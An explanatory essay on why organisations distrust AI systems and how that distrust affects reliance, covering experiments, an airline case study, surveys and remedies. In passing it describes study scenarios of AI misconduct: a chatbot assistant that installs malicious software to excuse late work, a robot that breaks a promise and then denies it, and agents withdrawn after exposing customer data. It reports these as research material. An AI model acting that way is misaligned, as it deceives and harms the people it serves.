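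The example also shows why engineers could struggle to fix such a tool. With 300 people hiding, a better algorithm that described 95% of the others correctly would raise overall accuracy only from 65% to about 68%. The firm could check whether missing data are the cause by comparing the map's accuracy for people with complete and incomplete data. If accuracy were 90% for the first group and 40% for the second, missing data would be the main problem. If it were 50% for both, the algorithm would be bad whether or not people hid.

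Vuori and her co-authors don't appear to have made this comparison. *Unlock AI's Full Potential*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, draws on interviews, company documents and statistics on how much people used the tool. This evidence supports each step of the cycle but doesn't show how much of the decline each one caused. One employee said of the tool that "nothing worked at all", and a system that infers people's skills from their calendars might well do badly even with honest data.

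GlobalTech may have had a milder version of the same problem. Operations staff thought little of the analysts, gave low priority to getting them data, and then received a poor report that confirmed their opinion. But the study doesn't establish that they neglected the request because of distrust, and they may just have been busy.

### From one AI system to others

Distrust can also spread between systems with different makers and data. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In a typical study, people read that either an algorithm or a person working for one American state had miscalculated residents' benefits. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes in a different state.

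| What participants read | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| A news story about wrongly cut disability care | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| A report of wrong unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same report, with a note that the states' algorithms (or staff) have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

People expected a second algorithm to fail more than they expected a second person to. Longoni and colleagues think this is because people see algorithms as similar to one another. The third row supports this explanation, since the gap nearly disappeared when participants read that the algorithms were different. In another study, the gap disappeared when the second algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision. The effect did not depend on how much people knew about AI, and it also appeared in a sample of people with a background in technology.

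These participants had all read about a failure before they gave a rating, so part of the gap might reflect an existing low opinion of algorithms. The note about differences makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because it should have done little to change a general dislike of algorithms. The effect also seems to influence what people intend to do. Parents who had read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to apply for family benefits from a state that used one than parents who had read the same story about a person. The difference was about a point on the seven-point scale.

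*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in four more experiments, but attributes it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. Both explanations could be true, since someone might believe that algorithms are all alike and that none of them improves.

The evidence is less clear for misconduct than for errors. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) told participants about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot, that installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely assistants of the same kind were to behave immorally. The misconduct raised the rating by 1.2 points for chatbots and 0.8 for humans, compared with a story in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but the difference between these increases was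 not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general. Participants thought worse of all AIs after the AI's misconduct, but did not think worse of all humans after the human's. This may be what Manoli and colleagues call a double standard, but participants had met many humans and knew much less about AIs, so they could reasonably learn more about AIs from one bad example. The first experiment seems the fairer test because it compared two narrow groups, and it found no clear difference.

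In most of this research, people react to short scenarios about systems they will never use. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a study in which people instead worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use unrelated ones.

Whether it is a mistake to distrust one AI system because another failed depends on what the two share. The states in Longoni and colleagues' scenario had hired different contractors, so Michigan's failure was little evidence about Arkansas's system. But if a law firm's contract checker and its customer chatbot run on the same language model, a serious fault in one is a good reason to examine the other. A company that doesn't know which model its suppliers use can't tell whether a fault in one system should make it doubt another.

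### Refusing a system because of where it comes from

Some people would refuse every AI system from a particular country. In April 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese AI. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as developers of concern. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The chairmen sent their first letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

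Objections to a model's origin cover several worries, and they don't all apply to the same products.

- **Data.** The House committee on China said in an earlier report, which CyberScoop covered, that DeepSeek's website and app were a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, with no outside connection, closes this channel.
- **Built-in behaviour.** A State Department spokesperson said that Chinese models censor dissent and promote Beijing's views, as Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* reports. Downloading a model doesn't remove such tendencies. A company can test for them, but someone who suspects the developer of hiding something will also doubt that the tests would find it.
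- **Dependence.** CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that widespread use of Chinese AI gives China's government leverage, even if it does nothing to bring this about. It wants policymakers to judge the risk by what the systems can do, and not just by how far behind American ones they are.

The worry about dependence is a clear case of non-performance distrust because it grows as the models improve, since companies only come to depend on models that work. The other two worries require companies to distinguish more carefully between products. A company makes much the same mistake as Longoni and colleagues' participants if it bans both DeepSeek's app and a downloaded Alibaba model on the grounds that they might send its data to China.

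Meanwhile, American companies have been using more Chinese AI. In July 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security said the two chairmen were still investigating companies that build Chinese open-weight models into consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive information. Lawmakers also want to know whether companies choose these models because American ones cost too much or have too many restrictions, according to Slashdot. If so, price or convenience mattered more to those companies than the security concern. Quality has also become less of an obstacle. A commission that advises Congress on China has concluded that Chinese labs have narrowed the gap with the best Western models, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

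This doesn't show that the companies trust the developers. They may rely on the models despite distrusting the developers, because they have decided that their own computers are enough protection. An investigation of companies that use the models also can't show how common it is to refuse them, because the chairmen would have nothing to investigate at a bank that had quietly ruled them out.

The companies and the chairmen also have different things to lose. Suppose a Chinese model saves a company 2 million dollars a year, but carries a 1% chance each year of a security breach that would cost the company 50 million. The company's expected loss is 500,000 dollars a year, which is less than it saves, so it should keep the model. If the breach would also cost other people 300 million, the total expected loss is 3.5 million a year, and the country would be better off if the company paid for a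 different model. The company could agree with the chairmen on all these figures and still not switch, because most of the loss would fall on others.

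## How each kind of distrust changes reliance

An organisation that distrusts an AI system can still use it. It can check the system's work, let it advise but not act, or keep it for some tasks and drop it for others. If performance-based and non-performance distrust differ in more than name, they should lead to different choices. Three hypotheses follow from the distinction:

1. Containment: distrust based on measured errors reduces reliance only on the task where the errors occur.
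2. Recovery: this distrust lifts when results improve, and reliance returns.
3. Limited authority: non-performance distrust restricts what a system may do alone, even while it performs well.

Under the rule for checking invoices, performance distrust stays confined to the task that caused it, because each task has its own error rate. Reliance recovers once that rate is low enough that checks are no longer worthwhile. Non-performance distrust by definition doesn't depend on performance, so a better score gives no one a reason to lift the limits on the system's authority.

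Experiments give only mixed support to the idea that distrust stays with the system that failed and fades once that system improves. Longoni and colleagues found that people who read about one algorithm's failure expected other algorithms to fail too. In the Paderborn experiment, distrust remained after the advice improved, although participants said they relied on the advice as much as before. Employees in Ghasemaghaei's study relied less on advice that contradicted company policy, but they had no say in how much authority the system had, so evidence about authority has to come from workplaces.

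### Three departments of one airline

*In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?* (2026) describes how three departments of a European airline, which the researchers call BlueSky, introduced AI. The researchers conducted 21 interviews, and one of them spent 48 hours at the airline in meetings, demonstrations and informal conversations. Each department at some point gave its system a good deal of freedom and later involved people again.

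A pricing department bought a system that forecasts demand and recommends fares. At first its analysts let the system only make recommendations and send alerts, because they doubted that software could match someone who had managed a route for years. They hadn't measured any errors.

On one route, BlueSky competed with a low-cost airline, and the analysts had always kept fares close to the competitor's. The system kept recommending higher fares. When the analysts followed these recommendations, ticket sales rose and the flights left full. Trials on similar routes had the same results, so the department let the system set fares on such routes by itself. The department's head wanted "as little intervention in the system as possible".

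Reliance clearly followed results here, though this isn't quite recovery, because the system had never failed. The analysts had predicted that it would add little, and they were wrong. They could also easily measure success, since a full flight at a higher fare earns more regardless of why it filled.

A train accident disrupted a regional rail service and left residents with no way to travel except by air. Demand for flights jumped, and the airline's pricing system raised fares. The analysts halted the system, even though it had detected the demand correctly and was working as the airline intended. A team leader explained that they didn't want to charge high prices when people had no other transport.

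This distrust was value-based, because a system that predicted demand even better would have raised the fares at least as much. But the analysts' motives were mixed. One worried that angry passengers would leave and that winning them back would take a lot of time and money. That concern was commercial, and a score that counted revenue over several years might have captured it.

The department paused the system to change its rules and thresholds. Afterwards, the department continued to automate routine pricing, while analysts watched for situations in which the most profitable fare would be unfair. This supports the limited authority hypothesis, but the lasting restriction applied only to pricing in a crisis.

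At the airline's cargo department, freight shares the hold with passengers' luggage, and nobody knows how much luggage there will be until the last minute. Cargo officers used to contact several departments for information, then accept or refuse freight largely on experience. The airline's data scientists built a tool that forecast the free space on every flight, and the cargo manager calculated that it could bring in almost a million in extra revenue.

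For one flight, the tool forecast 450 kg of free space. To be safe, the cargo manager sent only 350 kg to the airport, and staff there couldn't load even that. The tool's data didn't include some of the causes of such errors. The office that controls an aircraft's weight distribution sometimes approved a load on one flight and refused the same load on an identical one, and some loaders packed the hold much better than others. A few months later the airline acquired a new aircraft, and the forecasts went wrong again.

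Staff began regularly comparing the forecasts with actual outcomes and added buffers for future errors. People took over the decisions that depended on last-minute changes. The data scientists still trusted the tool to combine data from many departments, which is consistent with containment.

In the third department, analysts built a model to help the marketing team choose which customers to phone about a new credit card. Previously, the airline had simply called people who had taken more than 20 trips. Several of the analysts had doctorates, and many avoided working with other departments because they thought outside opinions would bias their results. They followed a statistical rule of thumb and divided the customers into 11 groups. One analyst admitted that they had no idea what some of the groups represented, and the marketing team couldn't use the groups.

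The analysts ran the model again with advice from marketing, and worked out what the customers in each group had in common. They also began asking the marketing team at the outset how many groups it could handle. The software still did the grouping, but people now helped choose which customers went into the model and explained the results.

This case is closest to process-based distrust, since groups that fitted the data better would have been no easier to interpret. However, "distrust" may be too strong a word. According to the study, the marketing team had nothing against AI. It couldn't write a sales pitch for a group it couldn't describe, so it had reason to find the result useless but not to expect harm from it.

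### What people had to check

More human involvement meant something different in each department.

| | Pricing | Cargo | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Fares rose after a rail accident | The forecast space wasn't there | Nobody could interpret the customer groups |
| Had the system done its own task well? | Yes | No | Yes, by statistical measures |
| What people checked afterwards | Whether a fare was fair in the circumstances | Whether forecasts matched the actual space | Whether the groups made sense to marketing |
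| What they needed to know | Why demand had changed, and what the airline stood for | How earlier forecasts had turned out | Who the customers were and what the campaign was for |

The cargo officers' distrust is the only one of the three that is easy to express as a number. Suppose each kilogram of unused space loses the airline 2 euros, and each kilogram staff have to leave behind costs it 8 euros. The officer should then send an amount that has an 80% chance of fitting. At that amount, one more kilogram has an 80% chance of earning 2 euros and a 20% chance of costing 8 euros, so the expected gain and loss are both 1.60 euros.

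If the forecasts are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 kg, the officer should send about 84 kg less than the forecast. A better tool that halved the errors would shrink this buffer to about 42 kg. Reliance would recover as the results improved, without anyone having to change their opinion of the tool. BlueSky's staff may not have calculated their buffers this way, and the study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the buffers ever shrank.

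A buffer of this kind wouldn't have helped the pricing analysts. They could cap fare increases at, say, 30%, but a cap low enough to prevent exploitation after an accident might also block ordinary increases before a holiday. Someone has to know why demand has jumped. More accurate forecasts wouldn't supply that information, so the check remains worthwhile however accurate the forecasts become.

The researchers don't divide distrust by kind. They argue that staff in all three departments still trusted the AI's analytical abilities but came to distrust its fit with the situation, and that this combination leads organisations to have people and AI work together instead of automating fully. This describes what happened reasonably well but is weaker as an explanation, because the researchers inferred the distrust from the same interviews in which staff described bringing people back. They also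 treat a wrong cargo forecast and an unfair fare as the same sort of misfit, which hides the fact that each needs a different remedy.

Evidence from one airline can't establish the three hypotheses. Each kind of distrust appeared in only one department, so the differences could come from the tasks or the teams. Staff described events after they knew the outcomes, and people tend to remember their past decisions as more orderly than they were. The interviews covered the pricing department, the customer analysts and the data scientists, so the frustrated cargo manager and the puzzled marketers appear mainly in other people's accounts. None of the three systems was scrapped, and staff in a department that had scrapped its system after a breach might have described events very differently.

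### Withdrawing an agent

Many companies have gone further than BlueSky and withdrawn a system, at least for a while. A January 2026 survey covered 2,527 executives responsible for their companies' use of AI in communications, such as customer service chatbots (IT Brew, *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*). Among companies that had put an agent into use, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back because of a governance failure (Sinch, *Production is where the real story starts*, 2026). Sinch commissioned the survey (ITPro, *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*) and sells communications services that it presents as part of the solution.

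The leading reasons for withdrawing an agent were exposure of customers' data (31%), invented answers or risk to the brand (22%) and poor auditability, meaning the company couldn't establish what had gone wrong (16%). These appear to be shares of all companies that had deployed an agent, because together with a few other reasons they add up to about 74%, although Sinch describes them as shares of the companies that had withdrawn one. Among those that had withdrawn an agent, the figures would be about 42%, 30% and 22%.

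Exposing customers' data breaks a rule, and poor auditability is a failure of process. Together, these two problems account for nearly two-thirds of the withdrawals, and answering more questions correctly would have fixed neither. Invented answers could cause either kind of distrust.

The survey can't show that non-performance distrust leads to more withdrawals than poor performance does, because its question covered only governance failures. A company that scrapped its chatbot for failing to answer simple questions might well have answered "no". "Rolled back" also covers everything from an afternoon's pause to a permanent end.

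Companies that described their safeguards as fully mature were more likely to have withdrawn an agent (81%). Sinch thinks they noticed failures that others missed. That is plausible, but they may also run more agents and so have more chances to withdraw one, or they may have improved their safeguards because of an earlier withdrawal.

Withdrawing one agent doesn't seem to put companies off AI in general. ITPro reports that 98% of those surveyed were increasing their investment in AI. Among executives who felt confident that their company was ready for agents, 75% said their company had withdrawn one, almost the same share as overall. This is weak evidence against Sitkin and Roth's view that doubts about values spread from one context to the next, because people in charge of a company's AI strategy have good reasons to sound confident about it.

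Companies can also demote an agent instead of removing it. The research firm Gartner predicts that 40% of companies will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures, according to IT Brew.

### Letting AI advise but not act

Many large companies give their AI agents little authority. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 60 senior technology executives at American wholesalers, retailers and construction firms with annual revenue of at least a billion dollars. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look up information but not act on it. No company allowed full autonomy, and only 5% of retailers let agents act even with a person's approval, which would be a single company if the sample was split equally among the three industries.

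Wholesale was the industry in which every company restricted agents to looking things up. The wholesalers still used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, and they were the most likely to want partly autonomous AI within five years.

A company could impose the same restriction purely because of errors, so this is weaker support for the limited authority hypothesis than it seems. Suppose an agent misreads stock levels 1% of the time and each check costs 6 euros. If the agent only reports the level to a clerk, a mistake might waste 5 euros' worth of the clerk's time, so checking is never worthwhile. If the agent also orders new stock, a mistake might cost 2,000 euros, so checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 0.3%. The company should let the agent report stock levels unchecked but require human approval for every order, even if it has no doubts about the agent's values,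 workings or makers.

Restricted authority is therefore evidence of non-performance distrust only if the restriction remains once errors are so rare that checking costs more than it saves. The airline's pricing system nearly meets this condition. The PYMNTS survey doesn't, because it didn't establish how often the agents made mistakes. The companies in the VentureBeat surveys that kept human review after an agent passed its tests may have doubted the tests.

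Organisations can also delegate a lot of work to AI while keeping a human approval step. In August 2026, Uber attributed more than 70% of its requests for code changes to AI agents, according to Libnanews' *Developers*, but its process still provided for human approval or referral to an engineer. Looking only at the amount of delegated work would suggest far more trust in the agents than looking only at the approval step.

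### Why people rely on systems they distrust

Software developers are the best-documented example of people who use AI heavily without much trust in it. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it (ADTmag, 2026). In the same survey, 16.2% never used AI tools and 5.3% only planned to (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*). Even if all these non-users distrusted AI, at least 24% of developers used it while distrusting its accuracy, assuming that roughly the same people answered both questions.

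The 2026 survey asked about trust differently. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports these answers from 14,304 people.

| When respondents trusted AI's output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they could easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
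| Not sure, or did not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise from 31% to 87% in a year. Most of that rise could come from the new wording. Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the 87%, but might well have reported distrust in 2025.

The most popular answer, given by nearly half of the respondents, was to rely on code only after verifying it. This is barely trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because a developer who verifies code before accepting it avoids being vulnerable.

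Their use of AI fits this description. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so every day. When developing with AI, 67% used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. This gap may partly arise because fewer developers work on live systems. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited mainly through Stack Overflow, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes, so they may not represent developers in general.

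**Saving time** is probably the main reason for relying on a distrusted tool. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code, or 15 minutes to get a version from an AI tool and check it. If the AI's version is wrong, the developer discards it and writes the code from scratch. If the AI's version is right with probability *q*, the expected time is 15 + (1 − *q*) × 60 minutes, which is less than 60 whenever *q* is above 25%.

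A developer who confidently expects the tool to fail six times in ten should therefore still use it, because it will save 9 minutes on average. If getting and checking the code took 45 minutes, the developer would lose 21 minutes on average. The ease of checking can matter more than the error rate, which may be why so many developers made easy checking their condition for trusting AI.

Buntz's *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 403 American engineers and engineering students, in which 93% of those who used AI said it saved them time. Such estimates can be wrong, and experiments have had mixed results. According to Libnanews, three trials with 4,867 developers found that an AI assistant raised the number of tasks developers completed each week by 26%, but an early 2025 experiment with 16 experienced developers, working on projects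 they knew well, found the opposite. Checking also takes time. In a 2026 JetBrains survey, described in IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, 76% of frequent AI users said they coded faster, but 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI's output.

People often skip the checks that would make it safe to rely on AI. The Japanese technology site @IT (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Although 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. So at least 48% had some doubts about AI-written code and still sometimes added it unchecked. Even mild doubt counts as not fully trusting code, and many developers would say the same about a colleague's work. Still, the results suggest that a survey of distrust is a poor guide to how carefully people check.

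**Competition** can make people use a tool even when nobody tells them to. Marc Backes, a senior software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), finds coding with AI less fulfilling. His manager doesn't press him to use it, but he said, "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind." Companies face similar pressure from rivals, which may be why some American firms build on Chinese models despite the security warnings.

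Unlike a saving in time, this kind of pressure depends on what other people do. If all the firms in an industry distrusted a tool, each might still adopt it for fear that the others would, and they could all end up relying on a tool that none of them would have chosen alone.

**Mandates** are harder to document. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, as reposted on traeai, 50% of senior executives used AI agents daily, compared with 40% of developers, 38% of students and 28% of academic researchers. Stack Overflow links the differences to executives' support for AI and to productivity goals at work. But students, who have no employer to set such goals, were almost as likely as developers to use agents daily, so the figures are weak evidence that managers are forcing employees to use them.

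Where a mandate exists, distrust may appear in other behaviour, such as the vague calendar entries at the Scandinavian software firm. A manager who counted only the employees on the firm's map would have missed those entries.

**A lack of alternatives** keeps some systems in use after staff have seen them fail. Hospitals that kept Epic's first sepsis model may have had nothing better. Similarly, an officer in BlueSky's cargo department who refused to use the forecasts would have had to go back to contacting several departments and relying on experience. With that method, the airline used to send more cargo to the airport than its aircraft could carry, especially in summer.

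## Which remedies work for which kind

An organisation can respond to distrust of an AI system by changing the system, the rules around it, the people in charge of it, or just what users hear about it. Each remedy removes only some causes of distrust.

### Rules and contracts

Organisations that lack trust often turn to formal rules. In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth argued that such rules address doubts about reliability but ignore doubts about values. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

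1. A formal rule states what someone must do in a particular situation, and usually what happens if they don't.
2. This makes their behaviour in that situation more predictable, which answers doubts about reliability.
3. Doubts about values also concern situations that no rule covers.
4. More rules therefore leave those doubts largely where they were.

A contract that fines a supplier 1,000 euros for every late day gives the customer good reason to expect on-time deliveries. A clause against forging safety certificates is much less reassuring if the supplier has already forged some, since forgery was never allowed. Guo and colleagues add that, on this theory, rules can make matters worse by making people feel more distant from one another.

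Sitkin and Roth illustrated the theory with how organisations treated employees with HIV or AIDS. *Legalistic organizational responses to catastrophic illness* (1993) discusses the same problem and concludes that legalistic policies protected organisations well against lawsuits and loss of legitimacy, but only partly protected employees' rights. For example, a policy might stop a manager from dismissing an employee with HIV but not stop colleagues from avoiding them. Because Sitkin and Roth chose the case to illustrate the theory, its fit is weak evidence that the theory holds elsewhere.

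Contracts between firms provide a better test. *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict* (Malhotra and Lumineau, 2011) examines 102 business disputes from the files of one Western European law firm. It counts two kinds of clause in each contract. Control clauses restrict or punish the other firm, for example through confidentiality duties, termination rights and lawsuits. Coordination clauses keep the firms informed through regular reports and prompt notice of any departure from the agreement. The paper also measures how many of the 2,293 messages in these disputes expressed trust in the other firm's competence or goodwill.

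| More clauses of this kind | Trust in competence | Trust in goodwill | Willingness to continue the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Coordination | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |

The published coefficients suggest that each extra control clause was associated with a rise of about six percentage points in the share of messages expressing trust in competence and a fall of about five points in the share expressing trust in goodwill. Neither kind of clause was associated with greater trust in goodwill, which is what Sitkin and Roth would expect.

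It is less certain that the control clauses caused the loss of goodwill, because a firm that already suspected its partner would probably have asked for more of them. Malhotra and Lumineau found the same pattern when they left out firms that had dealt with each other before. This makes prior suspicion a less likely explanation, but a firm can be wary of a new partner because of the partner's reputation alone.

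A South Asian executive told one of the researchers about an unusual coordination clause in his contracts with American firms, which requires them to send every new project manager to his factory by car. The 18-kilometre drive takes three hours. He said that managers who haven't made it assume his firm is incompetent whenever something goes wrong.

Sitkin and Roth's theory applies better to an AI vendor than to its software. A vendor may resent a contract full of penalties, but an AI agent has no relationship with the shop that a rule could damage. Limits on software can also be harder to break than rules for people. An employee can break a rule about refunds, but a shop can make its payment system reject any refund above 200 euros that lacks a manager's code. Formal limits may therefore do more to reduce value-based distrust of an agent than of a person, at least where someone has foreseen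 the breach.

### Apologies and denials

An apology admits guilt but also suggests that the offence won't happen again. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) drew on Reeder and Brewer's theory of how people judge skill and honesty. They reasoned that admitting guilt does little damage after a mistake but a lot after a dishonest act, so they expected apologies to work better after incompetence and denials after dishonesty.

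In the first experiment, 200 students each played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video in which a recruiter confronted a candidate with a rumour that she had understated a client's income on a tax return. The rumour was either that she hadn't known the tax rules or that she had done it on purpose. She either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

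The results mostly fitted the prediction. When the candidate was accused of dishonesty, participants rated her integrity higher, were more willing to hire her and would have given her more responsibility if she denied it than if she apologised. When she was accused of incompetence, an apology generally worked better. This pattern did not appear in ratings of her competence or in a general measure of willingness to take a risk on her. In a second experiment, participants also saw evidence of her guilt or innocence, and they trusted a guilty candidate more if she had apologised.

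This conflicts with common advice to companies. Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication specialists have generally regarded an apology as the best way to restore a company's image. In ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021), a researcher who studied media coverage after company crises warns instead that a firm that apologises has admitted to a lack of integrity.

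Three studies have tried similar responses with machines. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don't Believe You*, had 82 people play a shooting game against a small robot. The robot promised not to use a weapon that froze the other player's spaceship, and then used it. The robot either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated, and after the round it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, participants could freeze the robot's ship, although another option would usually earn them more points.

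| Robot's first reaction | Froze the robot after an apology | Froze the robot after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| "I hit the wrong button" | 14% | 29% |
| Celebration | 30% | 60% |

On a trust questionnaire after the game, the robot that had claimed a mistake scored 3.54 out of 7 if it apologised and 2.73 if it denied the act, which matches the human pattern. After the celebration, trust was slightly higher following a denial than an apology, but the difference was not statistically significant. Denial after the celebration provoked the most retaliation.

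The robot's denial after the celebration was also obviously false, whereas participants in Kim and colleagues' first experiment had heard only a rumour. The robot was closer to the guilty candidate in their second experiment. A company whose logs record what its agent did is in a similar position, so it has little to gain from denying it, even if it is willing to lie.

*Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (Quinn, 2018) used a simulated assistant that helped taxi drivers choose customers and failed in 20% of rounds. Its messages attributed the failures either to its own mistakes, such as a miscalculated route, or to different priorities, such as sending the customer to another driver to improve the company's reputation. The 65 students in the analysis rated their trust from 0 to 100.

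| Type of failure | Trust when it apologised | Trust when it denied fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 69.7 | 66.8 |
| Different priorities | 61.6 | 71.2 |

Apologies worked significantly better after mistakes than after failures due to different priorities. Denials averaged ten points higher after failures due to different priorities than after mistakes, which resembles the human pattern, but this difference was not significant. The published spreads imply that a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 12.

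The taxi assistant responded to 40 failures in each block of 200 rounds, so some students read 40 apologies while it kept failing at the same rate. The type of message made no significant difference to how much the students said they relied on the assistant. No group saw failures without an apology or denial, so the experiment can compare the two responses but can't show that either repaired trust.

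In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 participants dealt with an online shop's chatbot that misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. Trust was higher when the chatbot then apologised, explained its answer or offered alternatives than in a group where it did nothing, but asking the customer questions didn't help. Apologies and technical explanations had similar effects. The chatbot only made comprehension errors, so the study can't show what works after a breach of values.

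These studies give fair support to apologies after a machine's mistakes and poor support to denials after its misconduct. But they measured trust rather than distrust, and Guo and colleagues point out that research on apologies and denials had not explained how they affect distrust.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table lists eight remedies available to organisations that change more than the wording of a message. For each, it gives the cause of distrust that the remedy can remove and some causes that it leaves in place.

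| Remedy | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Doubt that a test applies to the organisation's own cases | Breaches of values, missing reasons, distrust of the source |
| Retraining the model | Frequent errors | Whatever the training score omits |
| Explanations | Staff's inability to see why the system gave an answer | Lack of an appeal, unclear liability |
| Human approval | Fear that the system will act before anyone can stop it | Errors and breaches in what it proposes |
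| Outside audit | Dependence on the developer's own account | Objections to the system's purpose |
| Changed objectives or hard limits | Breaches that somebody has foreseen | Breaches that nobody has foreseen |
| Liability terms | Uncertainty about who pays | The cause of the harm |
| Change of supplier | Distrust of the old supplier | Bad data, distrust of the organisation itself |

Local validation can settle some doubts with little effort. The accountants who thought there was a 10% chance that their invoice system's true error rate was 5% rather than 1% could test it on 100 of their own invoices. If they found no more than one error, that chance would fall below 1%, and they could reasonably stop checking. Three errors would raise it to about 20%. The test can therefore justify more distrust as well as less. At the airline BlueSky, trials on the company's own routes led analysts to let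 the pricing system set some fares on its own, while the American hospital's pilot studies made its managers more doubtful about the radiology tools.

Retraining is the natural remedy for performance-based distrust, and Epic's second sepsis model outperformed the first at all four health systems that compared them. That doesn't show that reliance returned, because these hospitals had been using the first model all along. Retraining can also make value-based distrust worse if the training score rewards finished tasks but doesn't penalise broken rules.

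Explanations help when they let people check an answer. The lung radiologists could investigate their tool's findings themselves, so they used it even though it gave no reasons. Explanations do little for someone who rejects a system's purpose or the people behind it. Amsterdam's welfare algorithm was easy to interpret, but the Participation Council still wanted the city to stop. At the Scandinavian software firm, managers explained how they used employees' data, but the employees kept hiding it.

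Human approval leaves most causes of distrust in place, but it lets organisations rely on AI anyway, as with the AI-written code at Uber. This works only if the approver can see the problem. A manager can easily recognise a refund above 200 euros, but can't easily tell that a vendor is copying customer records to its own servers.

An outside audit lets an organisation rely on the auditor instead of the developer, which helps only if the organisation has better reason to trust the auditor. Guo and colleagues list the spread of auditing among the conditions that earlier researchers linked to growing distrust, so more audits won't necessarily reassure people. In Amsterdam, outside reviews didn't win over the Participation Council.

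The most direct remedy for value-based distrust is to change what the system tries to do or can do. BlueSky's analysts changed their pricing system's rules after the rail accident and then resumed automating routine fares, which is some of the clearest evidence of reliance returning after a breach. But changing the objective can create new breaches. When Amsterdam's data scientists reduced the algorithm's bias against one group, a bias against others appeared in the pilot.

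Liability terms can make a system worth buying. The clinic, for example, would gain money only if the vendor paid for the tool's mistakes. Whether payment also restores trust seems to depend on the offence. Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) tested this in two experiments in *Is Trust for Sale?* In the first, participants read about someone who lost 100 dollars through another person's poor skill or dishonesty and received nothing, 100 dollars or 150 dollars in compensation. In the second, Belgian students watched another player, whose moves the researchers had programmed, cost a partner 3 euros, and then chose which of the two to work with.

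Compensation helped to restore trust after incompetence but not after dishonesty, and paying more than the loss had no extra benefit. The losses were small and between individuals, so these findings are only a rough guide to contracts between companies. They suggest that a vendor could restore some trust by compensating a client for a miscalculated invoice, but not for secretly selling the client's data. Since the right to sue is also a control clause, a client that insists on strict liability may come to trust the vendor's competence more and its goodwill less.

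Changing the supplier removes distrust of a particular firm, but it doesn't help if the new product runs on the same underlying model or if the buyer's own records caused the errors. Guo and colleagues suggest that replacing the individuals who did wrong may restore trust in a few areas without removing distrust of the whole organisation. Changing the supplier also does little if employees think their employer will use the tool to choose whom to dismiss.

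In such cases, it may help to give the people who distrust a system some control over it. Staff at GlobalTech came to trust the algorithms more once operations experts helped to develop them, though the pandemic may have contributed. Sitkin's later work also suggests that sharing control can help. Duke's Fuqua School of Business describes a Jordanian textile factory with Israeli owners, where relations between the owners and local managers became strained during the Intifada in October 2000. The owners introduced shared governance, and cooperation increased.

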